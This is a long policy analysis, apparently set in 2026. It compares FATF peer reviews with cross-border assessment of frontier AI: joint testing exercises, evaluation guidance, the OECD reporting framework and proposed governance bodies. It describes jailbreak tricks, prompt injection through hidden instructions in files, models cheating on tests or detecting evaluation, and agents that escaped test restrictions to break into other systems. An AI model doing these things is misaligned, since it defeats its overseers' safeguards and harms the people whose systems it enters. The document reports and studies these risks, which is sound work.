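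Assessors have begun to apply the new text. In 2024 they graded India "partially compliant" on Recommendation 8 and raised concerns about burdensome registration and audit requirements. In December 2025 Belgium received the same grade because it had not identified which of its non-profits were at high risk. A government can therefore get a lower grade for overburdening charities as well as for doing too little. But Recommendation 8 is not one of the six core Recommendations, so a single poor grade on it has little effect. India still went into regular follow-up, the lighter track.

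It is hard to say how common these harms are. In a December 2025 survey by the Charity & Security Network, cited in a Just Security article, non-profits, donors and financial institutions described late grants, delayed emergency relief and even the closure of partner organisations. The survey is good evidence that such problems occur, but only 31 organisations took part, and the network campaigns on this issue and employs one of the article's authors.

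### Who ends up on the grey list

In October 2026 the FATF removed four countries from the grey list and added none, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The FATF had listed 22 in June, so 18 remained. Five are in the Middle East, four in Africa, four in Asia and the Pacific, four in the Americas (counting the British Virgin Islands), and one, Bosnia and Herzegovina, in Europe. None is a member of the FATF, whose members produce about 85 per cent of the world's GDP.

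Africa's share of the list used to be much larger. Insight Threat Intelligence counted 12 African countries on it in June 2025 and argued that listing falls disproportionately on the Global South, where governments have less capacity to apply complicated rules. Eight of the 12 had left the list by the end of October 2026. This suggests that the FATF removes countries once they have done the work, but it doesn't settle whether they should have been listed.

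The FATF's defence is that poorer countries have weaker systems. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries had received the lowest effectiveness grade. The defence is quite plausible, since a state that struggles to pay its police will not investigate many complex financial crimes. But the figure comes from the FATF's own assessors, so it cannot show that they grade fairly without an independent measure of performance, and no good one exists.

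Some results are evidence against a simple bias towards rich or powerful countries. RUSI's *Opening the Door* (2026), a commentary from a British security think tank, notes that Latvia has received the top grade on five outcomes in the current round, while Singapore received it on none. The FATF members Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa have all been on the grey list in recent years, although no G7 country ever has.

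A more convincing complaint is that even fair grades can direct attention to the wrong places. Britain came out top in its 2018 evaluation but, according to RUSI, still attracted illicit money from around the world. A moderate weakness in London can do more damage abroad than a complete absence of controls in a country with only a few banks. Assessors are supposed to consider a country's risks when they grade it, but the grey list's thresholds are based only on the number of poor grades.

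The FATF addressed part of this complaint in October 2024, when it adopted the filter that steers listing towards richer countries and those with larger financial sectors. The FATF (2024) expected the change could halve the number of low-capacity countries listed in the new round. Tom Keatinge, a financial crime specialist at the same think tank, said in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) that the FATF should also apply higher standards to the international financial centres that handle illicit money.

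### The United States in 2026

The United States is a founding member of the FATF and the country best able to ignore the FATF. Assessors visited it in March 2026, the plenary adopted their report in October, and the FATF (2026) published the evaluation on 1 December.

The report does seriously criticise the United States. According to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026), the country received the worst grade, low, on two of the 11 effectiveness outcomes: the transparency of company ownership and the supervision of businesses outside finance. The second was graded low because lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company formation agents still have no comprehensive duties to prevent money laundering. The other nine outcomes were graded high or substantial, with praise for law enforcement, asset recovery and the supervision of banks. The table compares these results with those of Singapore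 and Canada. Canada's grades come from Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026).

| 2026 evaluation | Singapore | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes graded high or substantial | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Outcomes graded moderate | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Outcomes graded low | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Recommendations graded compliant or largely compliant, out of 40 | 38 | 36 | 30 |
| Follow-up | Regular | Regular | Enhanced |

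Company ownership is also a clear case of compliance on paper that did not last. The FATF had given the United States the same low grade in 2016. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, and reporting began in January 2024. That year the FATF raised the country's technical grade on Recommendation 24 to "largely compliant", partly because of the Act, according to JD Supra. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. The original rule would have covered about 32 million companies, while the new one covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, which do not have to name American owners. The FATF has now lowered the grade on Recommendation 24 to "partially compliant".

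The US government does not seem to have been deterred. In August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information it had already collected on Americans. It cited privacy and information security, which are real concerns for a database that had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies. But on the FATF's normal timetable, the government would already have seen a draft report with proposed grades. In November, more than three weeks before the report became public, the Treasury issued a press release with a headline about the FATF's recognition of how effective the American system was.

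The FATF now wants the United States to remove the exemption for its own citizens within three years, which would mean reversing the August rule. The deadline falls after the next presidential election, so a new administration might do this. If the exemption stays, the FATF could eventually consider suspending US membership, but it is hard to imagine members agreeing to suspend the country that issues the dollar.

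The published grades suggest that the United States stayed off the grey list because it didn't meet the thresholds for referral, not because of its power. It had ten weak technical grades, when 15 would trigger a referral, and two poor outcomes, when the relevant threshold is at least six. A small country with the same grades would have stayed off the list too. The thresholds still treat countries unequally, because a low grade for company ownership counts the same in a country with tens of millions of companies as it does in one with a few thousand.

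The long American delay over the final part of Basel III raises a similar issue, because it spread to other countries. Britain put off its own start, saying it wanted to know what the Americans would do, and the EU postponed the rules on banks' trading activities for the same reason. When a large member holds back, others worry that complying will put their own banks at a disadvantage. A smaller country's delay would hardly have had this effect.

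### Possible changes to the reviews

WHO could make health scores better by checking after each major epidemic which indicators had predicted the outcome, using corrections for age and missing data that it had chosen in advance. It could then drop those that never do. Haider and colleagues suggest adding a measure of how healthy the population is. Drills would also help, since they test what officials do under pressure as well as what equipment and plans they have. Developers' tests of AI models also need to be checked against what happens when the models are used.

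The FATF could discourage laws passed for show by grading effectiveness again at follow-up. The new three-year lists of recommended actions are a step towards this, at least for countries in enhanced follow-up. The FATF could also lower a grade as soon as a government weakens the law that earned it. The United States kept its better grade on Recommendation 24 for more than a year after it exempted nearly all the companies its law had covered. But extra reviews would need more assessors, and governments already struggle to lend enough staff.

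Side effects are easier to find if reviewers talk to the people who suffer them. Assessors could ask banks how many charities and money-transfer firms they had turned away, and count needless refusals against the country's supervisors. Britain is trying a broader version of this for its own evaluation, for which assessors are due to visit in June 2027. RUSI reports that the FATF's secretariat trained British researchers and voluntary organisations to submit evidence directly to the assessors, which it had never done before for a country under assessment. RUSI has set up a group to take part, so it is not a neutral source. But outside evidence would make assessors less dependent on what the government chooses to show them.

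Unequal treatment needs different remedies for weak and powerful countries. In October 2026 the FATF agreed to tailor its assessments of low-capacity countries so that those countries can start with the reforms that matter most, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). For large financial centres, the FATF could give more weight to failures that harm other countries. A low grade on company ownership would then be enough for a referral if criminals from all over the world use the centre's companies. This would be difficult to adopt because the members who would lose from it have to agree to it.

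An automatic rule might avoid that problem, because members can accept it before they know exactly whom it will hurt. The Basel Committee has such a rule for members that miss its January 2028 deadline, with no exception for large economies, but the only penalty is a poor grade published on a website. A penalty severe enough to worry the US government might also persuade it to leave. In January 2026, it announced its withdrawal from 66 other international organisations.

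## What already exists for assessing frontier AI across borders?

As of December 2026, governments have several ways to study frontier AI together, but none works like a mutual evaluation. Public institutes test models, sometimes jointly. Companies answer a questionnaire about their own safety practices, and two international groups of scientists summarise the research. ISO and IEC also write AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how organisations manage AI.

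| Part | Does it set standards? | Does it test AI systems? | Does it review anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network, which links testing institutes from ten members | It issues guidance on how to test models | Yes, in three joint exercises up to July 2025 | No |
| The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, with the OECD's reporting framework | Yes, for companies | No | No, companies describe their own practices |
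| National testing institutes, such as the British and American ones | They help to write guidance | Yes, usually by agreement with developers | Not other governments |
| The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel | No | No | No, they assess research |

### The Network

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although it has the strongest developers outside the United States. The Network has no founding treaty. In its mission statement, it planned joint tests, common guidance and shared research. It also said that members would exchange results from their domestic tests "as appropriate", so a member can keep any result to itself.

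CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a changed mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The name no longer includes "safety", and the emphasis is on how to measure what AI systems can do. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, says that American participation should promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The narrower mandate may have helped to keep the United States in the Network while the country was leaving dozens of other organisations. But the American aims would make it harder to bring in China.

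Britain became Network Coordinator for 2026 and promised to lead the drafting of detailed guidance. In February the members published a list of points they agreed on. Some of those in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, sound obvious, such as deciding what a test is for before running it. Others would change common practice if testers followed them, such as stating how uncertain each result is and reporting enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Members had not agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on whether testers should always start from a theory of how a capability could lead to real harm.

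### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers, often with the help of a second AI model. It assumes that testers will use existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

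Testers should first write down why they are running the test and what they want to measure. They then choose a benchmark that measures it and is neither too easy nor too hard. If all the leading models score close to 100 per cent, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Testers should also consider whether the questions have leaked into a model's training data, since a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is.

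Much of the guidance concerns elicitation, or finding the instructions and settings that bring out what a model can do. A model may fail a task because the tester worded it badly. Testers can try many wordings, but if they pick the one that does best on the questions used for the final score, they will overstate the model's ability. The Network therefore suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for refining the method, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score only.

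This is sound advice, but it uses up questions quickly. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. If a tester kept only 25 questions for the final score and the model answered 21 correctly, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 65 to 94 per cent. Two models of quite different ability could easily get that score. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions is what matters.

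When the test runs, the Network wants testers to:

- try each question several times, because a model's answers vary;
- compare a sample of the automated grades with human judgements;
- keep full records of what the model received and produced, with its version and settings;
- read transcripts for signs of cheating, such as a model that looks up the answers online or disables a check it is failing;
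- report any sign that the model recognised it was being tested, since it may behave differently in normal use.

The guidance is specific enough to judge a tester's work against, so it could serve as a standard. Nobody judges testers' work against it yet, and the Network has no procedure for checking whether testers, including its own members, follow it. The guidance could gain force in other ways, for instance if a ministry wrote it into a contract. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers' tests to be valid and reproducible, and a regulator could use the guidance to interpret those terms.

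The bigger limitation is that the Network's guidance does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break through a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. A government deciding whether a frontier system is safe to release would need most of these. Starting with automated tests is still reasonable, because new testing organisations are likely to run them first and governments can agree on them more easily. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that Network members will pay particular attention to agents next.

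### Three joint exercises

The members have also tested models together, mainly to find out why different institutes get different results.

| Exercise | Who ran the models? | Which models? | What did they test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and ability in 14 languages |
| February 2025, languages | Singapore in all ten languages, with separate runs by Japan in Japanese and Australia in Mandarin | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu |
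| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models in the main test | Agents working in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | United Kingdom, EU AI Office and Australia | Two unnamed open models | Agents solving hacking puzzles |

In the November 2024 pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, and their scores differed by more than five percentage points. They shared code and read one another's transcripts to find out why (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The scores differed because the institutes extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much it could write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the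 American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

The gap in reading comprehension scores was partly deliberate. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving their instructions, while the British and Singaporeans kept theirs basic. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. If each country had restricted models that scored above 80, this one would have been restricted only in the United States. Both outcomes would have been valid, because the American test measured something closer to the model's best performance. A common rule would therefore have to specify how much effort testers should put into getting the best performance from a model.

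Besides a cybersecurity part, the February 2025 exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against the tricks. In the Japanese institute's own tests, such tricks succeeded against one model 64 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26 per cent in English.

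An AI model graded the answers first, and people who knew the language then checked them. The two disagreed on nearly 19 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Often the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

Overall agreement can hide how serious this is. On one set of 800 Japanese answers, the AI grader and the human graders agreed about 93 per cent of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. But the AI grader passed more than half (59 of 111) of the answers that the human graders found unacceptable, which are the ones the test was designed to detect. The human graders could also see the AI grader's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

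Some disagreements were about what counts as harm rather than about software, and countries that share a test still need to settle that question. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that a question about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a test of piracy, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. The French grader thought an answer to a question on disabling copyright protection gave enough detail for someone to act on, while the English grader thought a similar answer did not.

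Agents made all of this harder. In the July 2025 exercise, an agent might be asked to commit fraud, or be given an innocent task involving a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found that one model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average across the languages, and the other in about 23 per cent. Human and AI graders disagreed on between 15 and 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the language and the grader.

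A safe result could also be misleading. In Farsi, agents often started a harmful task but failed to finish it because they could not use the translated tools properly. An international body that counted only completed tasks might have mistaken this incompetence for safety. The Canadian institute, which analysed the Farsi results, expects the models to become less safe in that language as they become more competent.

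Technical faults affected the cybersecurity tests. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On one benchmark, a keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The faults did not necessarily cause all of these failures, because the agents could still have solved the puzzles by other means. But a government relying on the scores might have underestimated what the models could do.

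These exercises were good science, and the Network was frank about their errors, but they were not inspections of developers. In both 2025 exercises, the Network either left the models unnamed or did not say which result belonged to which model. Some samples were also too small for precise comparisons. In the fraud and data-leak tests, each model attempted 156 tasks per language, so a difference of two percentage points meant about three tasks.

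Members also had very different roles in the exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published records and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Canada has no record of running a model in any of the exercises either, and it is a rich country, so money does not fully explain the division. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted larger roles. The AI graders in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice this had little control over the graders. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

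The United States did not take part in the third exercise. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no later exercise. The Network has held meetings and written guidance since then, but its latest published results from joint testing are more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's questionnaire

The other main strand concerns companies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Its measures include identifying and reducing risks before and after release, reporting publicly on what systems can and cannot do, and investing in security. The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies apply the code, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024).

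The OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025, originally with seven sections on subjects such as finding and managing risks, handling incidents, and marking AI-generated content. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to take part in the first round. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced reports from 19 organisations, and Perset and Fialho Esposito later analysed 20.

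The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that organisations must report at least once a year and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD publishes the reports but does not grade them or send anyone to check them. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD does not consider listing a company to be an endorsement or certification.

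This resembles the first stage of an FATF evaluation, when a country submits its questionnaire, but without the later stages. A company could describe an impressive safety process that its engineers ignore, and an outsider would probably learn of it only from a leak or an accident. The chance that reviewers find and publish a failure, the q in the compliance condition, is therefore close to zero. A company could also truthfully describe weak precautions and face no formal consequence.

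The reports may still be useful. Companies can borrow ideas from one another, much as officials in the anti-corruption reviews said they learned from their colleagues even where there was little pressure. Customers and journalists can compare the companies' answers and later hold them to their published claims.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire, designed to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized firms. More than 50 companies had pledged to complete it (OECD 2026). The OECD's next analysis will include reports that arrived by 1 September. The revision extends the framework from large developers to a much wider range of companies that make or use AI, but it adds no outside checks. The wider reach should improve ordinary business practice, but it adds little information about the few companies whose systems could cause the most serious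 harm.

### National testing

Governments mostly test frontier models at national level. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023 and given its current name in 2025, tests models by agreement with developers, sometimes before release. It also makes Inspect, free software for running model tests. The Network's guidance recommends Inspect and Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore. A country that supplies testing tools will influence how others test, even without instructing them.

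In 2024, Britain and the United States tested an unreleased upgrade of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in parallel. They published the results that November, after the model's release. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of its biological, cyber and software abilities and its safeguards. This came closer to an international assessment of a frontier system than the Network's own exercises have, but it depended on Anthropic's consent and on trust between two close allies.

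The American institute, part of NIST, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. It has worked with the company Scale AI to develop a test of 600 chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried the test on about 30 frontier models, which usually answered a question even when they identified it as potentially dangerous.

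The developers of that test keep its questions private so that models cannot be trained on them. In July 2026, NIST began a separate programme that also tests models on hidden data, at first in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Secrecy makes the scores more trustworthy, but a foreign government cannot easily check a test it is not allowed to see. Canada's institute suggests that testers publish their general method and share sensitive material only with trusted bodies, such as the Network's members. INPO's confidential reviews of nuclear plants worked similarly, and outsiders had to trust its judgement too.

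In August 2026 the White House completed a framework, ordered by President Trump in June, for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers can decline to take part (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a document promising to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. These outside testers have no uniform rules, depend on the companies for access, and may have conflicts of interest (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

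The EU's AI Office belongs to the Network, but unlike the British and American institutes, it is also part of a regulator. The AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers over companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Some members of the Network can therefore require a developer to hand over information, while others have to ask. An international system could use results from all of them, but a developer that refused would be rejecting a legal demand in some places and a voluntary request in others.

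### Shared assessments of the evidence

Governments also have two sources of shared scientific advice. In the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, experts from many countries, including China, summarise research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and asked it for yearly reports that inform policy without prescribing it.

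Both can help governments agree on the facts before they negotiate a standard. Neither judges individual countries or companies, and neither publishes a list of governments that ignore its findings.

### Who checks the governments?

None of these arrangements examines how well a government oversees its developers. The FATF assesses whether Singapore's police catch money launderers and its courts punish them. No equivalent body seems to check whether the American tests cover every leading developer, whether Britain's institute gets access to models early enough to matter, or what either government does when a model performs alarmingly well at a dangerous task.

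Some reviews of national AI policy come close to a cross-border assessment of frontier AI. The OECD published a review of Germany in 2024, and UNESCO helps governments assess how ready they are to apply its recommendation on the ethics of AI. Both cover a broad range of topics, including research funding, skills and data protection. Neither is a regular review in which officials from other countries judge a government's supervision of frontier developers against a common standard.

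The 2024 pilot exercise included a small part of what such a review would involve. Officials from three governments shared their code and records with one another and found out why their results differed. Singapore published a corrected score. The officials were checking a test of school mathematics, and no government's reputation depended on the result.

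## What international bodies have been proposed for frontier AI, and who would join?

In 2023, researchers and politicians suggested a range of global institutions for AI, modelled on bodies such as the UN's climate science panel and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Within a year, the search for a single institution had faded. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) attributed this to the variety of problems and actors and to difficult geopolitics, and reported that many people now expected several overlapping institutions instead. Interest revived in 2026, after AI agents being tested at several developers escaped their restrictions and broke into other organisations' systems. The newer proposals differ mainly in whom the body would assess and the consequences of a poor assessment.

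### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country regulates its AI developers to an agreed standard, an approach called jurisdictional certification. National regulators would supervise individual companies. Governments with leading developers worry that international inspectors could help spread sensitive technology, so they may more readily accept a body that examines their regulators.

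Members would back the certificate by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and they could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to such countries. If a car maker in a certified country designed its brakes with a model from an uncertified one, other members might have to refuse the cars. That is a severe penalty, but customs officers cannot see which model an engineer used, so they would depend heavily on what companies declared.

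Joint sanctions are hard to maintain because each country would rather keep trading and let the others make the sacrifice. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, after some lead time. A member that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Countries would then have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them.

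The scheme covers only civilian AI, and only risks on which governments can agree minimum rules. The paper allows a small group to start and others to join later. It also suggests that the organisation could monitor companies for countries that lack the staff to do so.

Robert Trager, the paper's lead author, returned to the idea in Foreign Affairs on 3 December 2026, arguing that leaders could found the body within months through a summit declaration, as the G7 did with the FATF (Trager 2026). Its standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, require outside safety tests, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict oversight. The body would certify countries that met the standards, publicly name those that did not, and ask members to trade AI technology only with countries that complied.

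The new version also relies on suppliers of computing power to pass on data about how developers use it, much as banks report suspicious transactions. Trager says it would be easy to check whether countries had adopted the standards, because laws are public. For example, nobody would need to send inspectors to California to find out whether the US government requires developers to report incidents. This is true of technical compliance, but FATF evaluations also assess effectiveness, which is harder to check.

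Trager also calls the FATF especially effective at changing how states behave. The research supports the claim that it gets states to pass laws, but not that it reduces money laundering.

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the FATF's risk group and headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, made a similar case in May. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, argues that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control because private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure that spans the world. Wagman proposes that panels of government and company experts assess both states and companies. The panels would judge outcomes rather than compliance with detailed technical rules, which would be out of date within months. States and companies with good results would gain market access and cooperation, while the rest would face rising costs,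 although Wagman does not explain who would impose them.

Judging countries by outcomes works reasonably well for money laundering, which happens every day, but less well for rare disasters, because a country with careless developers could go years without one.

### A forum of governments

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, prefers a forum, possibly led by the United States, in which governments would agree on standards. After he raised the idea at the G7 summit in June 2026, his colleague Chris Lehane described it to reporters as a place for "the different democratic countries" to work together. Semafor reports that Lehane hoped the standards would help these countries keep access to frontier models.

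So the main reward for taking part would be access to American products, which the US government can withhold, as it had just done with Anthropic's two models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. A foreign government might reasonably conclude that it needed a seat in the forum, and also that it should depend less on American models.

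Mark Carney has compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board. Like the Board, the forum would probably work by consensus and give no overall grades. Its membership would differ, because China belongs to the Board and a forum for democracies would exclude China.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, proposes common measurements, common procedures for reporting incidents, and a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other. One of its headings is "The United States should lead". Two days later, Sam Altman called for global standards at the UN Security Council and said that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, he and his co-founder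 Greg Brockman supported limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which would be a far more demanding standard than a common form for reporting incidents.

### A self-regulator for developers

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body to oversee developers. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms and fines those that break the rules. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* contrasts this with a plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, modelled on the US aviation regulator. Amodei's plan would legally require outside tests of every model above a certain level of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research,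 and the authorities could block a release or impose fines based on revenue.

On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies tentatively call the proposed body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had apparently not done so by early December.

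They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they decided to go ahead without the government. Without government backing, the Standards Authority would lack much of what makes FINRA powerful. American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules. A developer could presumably leave the Standards Authority whenever its rules became inconvenient. The nuclear industry's INPO was also private, but a government regulator backed it.

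Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, argues in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that efforts like Hassabis's would give AI companies too much influence over how the body is run and financed. She thinks companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts.

Competition law could also be an obstacle. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption so that developers can agree on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He worries that companies already at the frontier would use coordination to protect their position. That's a real risk, although it would be smaller if outsiders wrote the standards.

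The White House has its own accord with six companies, including all three founders of the planned Authority. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. The companies will therefore probably choose their auditors before the Authority has certified any.

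### An agency for all countries

On 22 September, the Dutch government published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", signed by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They came from Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia, but neither the United States nor China signed (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026).

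Many poorer countries have reason to prefer a UN body to a forum of rich democracies. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that most African countries use frontier models without producing any, yet may suffer more than their share of the fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Poorer countries would have little say in a forum of rich democracies, as most countries did in the Basel Committee before 2009.

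The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a series of government meetings, whose next full session is in New York in May 2027. Its weakness is enforcement, because the United States and China can each veto Security Council decisions. A UN review without a penalty could be as easy to ignore as the Universal Periodic Review.

| Proposal | Whom would it assess? | What would back the result? |
|---|---|---|
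| Trager and colleagues' International AI Organization | Countries | Import bans and export controls, possibly compulsory for members |
| Trager's 2026 version | Countries | A public list, and trade in AI technology only with countries that comply |
| Wagman's panels | Countries and companies | Market access for those that comply, rising costs for others |
| OpenAI's forum | Not settled | Access to frontier models |
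| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Developers | Not settled |
| "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" | Frontier models, through mandatory tests | Not settled |

### The American and Chinese positions

The Trump administration has been hostile to new global structures for AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in his speech to the General Assembly, as Fladgate reports.

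His government has nonetheless moved towards more control at home. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals in Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The strictest would also place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If any of the three became law, the United States could meet much of an international standard without joining an international body. A certifying body could recognise this, just as the FATF assesses and lists non-member countries.

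Washington also seems more willing to deal with Beijing directly than through an organisation. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) mentions tentative American approaches to China and a possible hotline. In November Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to introduce joint safeguards, according to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of Trager's article. A deal between the two countries would cover most frontier AI development, but other countries would have no part in writing it and could not check whether either side complied.

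China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and backs two UN initiatives, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a Chinese ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI.

In July Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. According to the same column, he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", and Chinese officials fear that AI safety could become another excuse for restrictions. Trager's proposed body would give them reason for that fear, since its main penalty would be to withhold chips and other technology.

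### Britain and the middle powers

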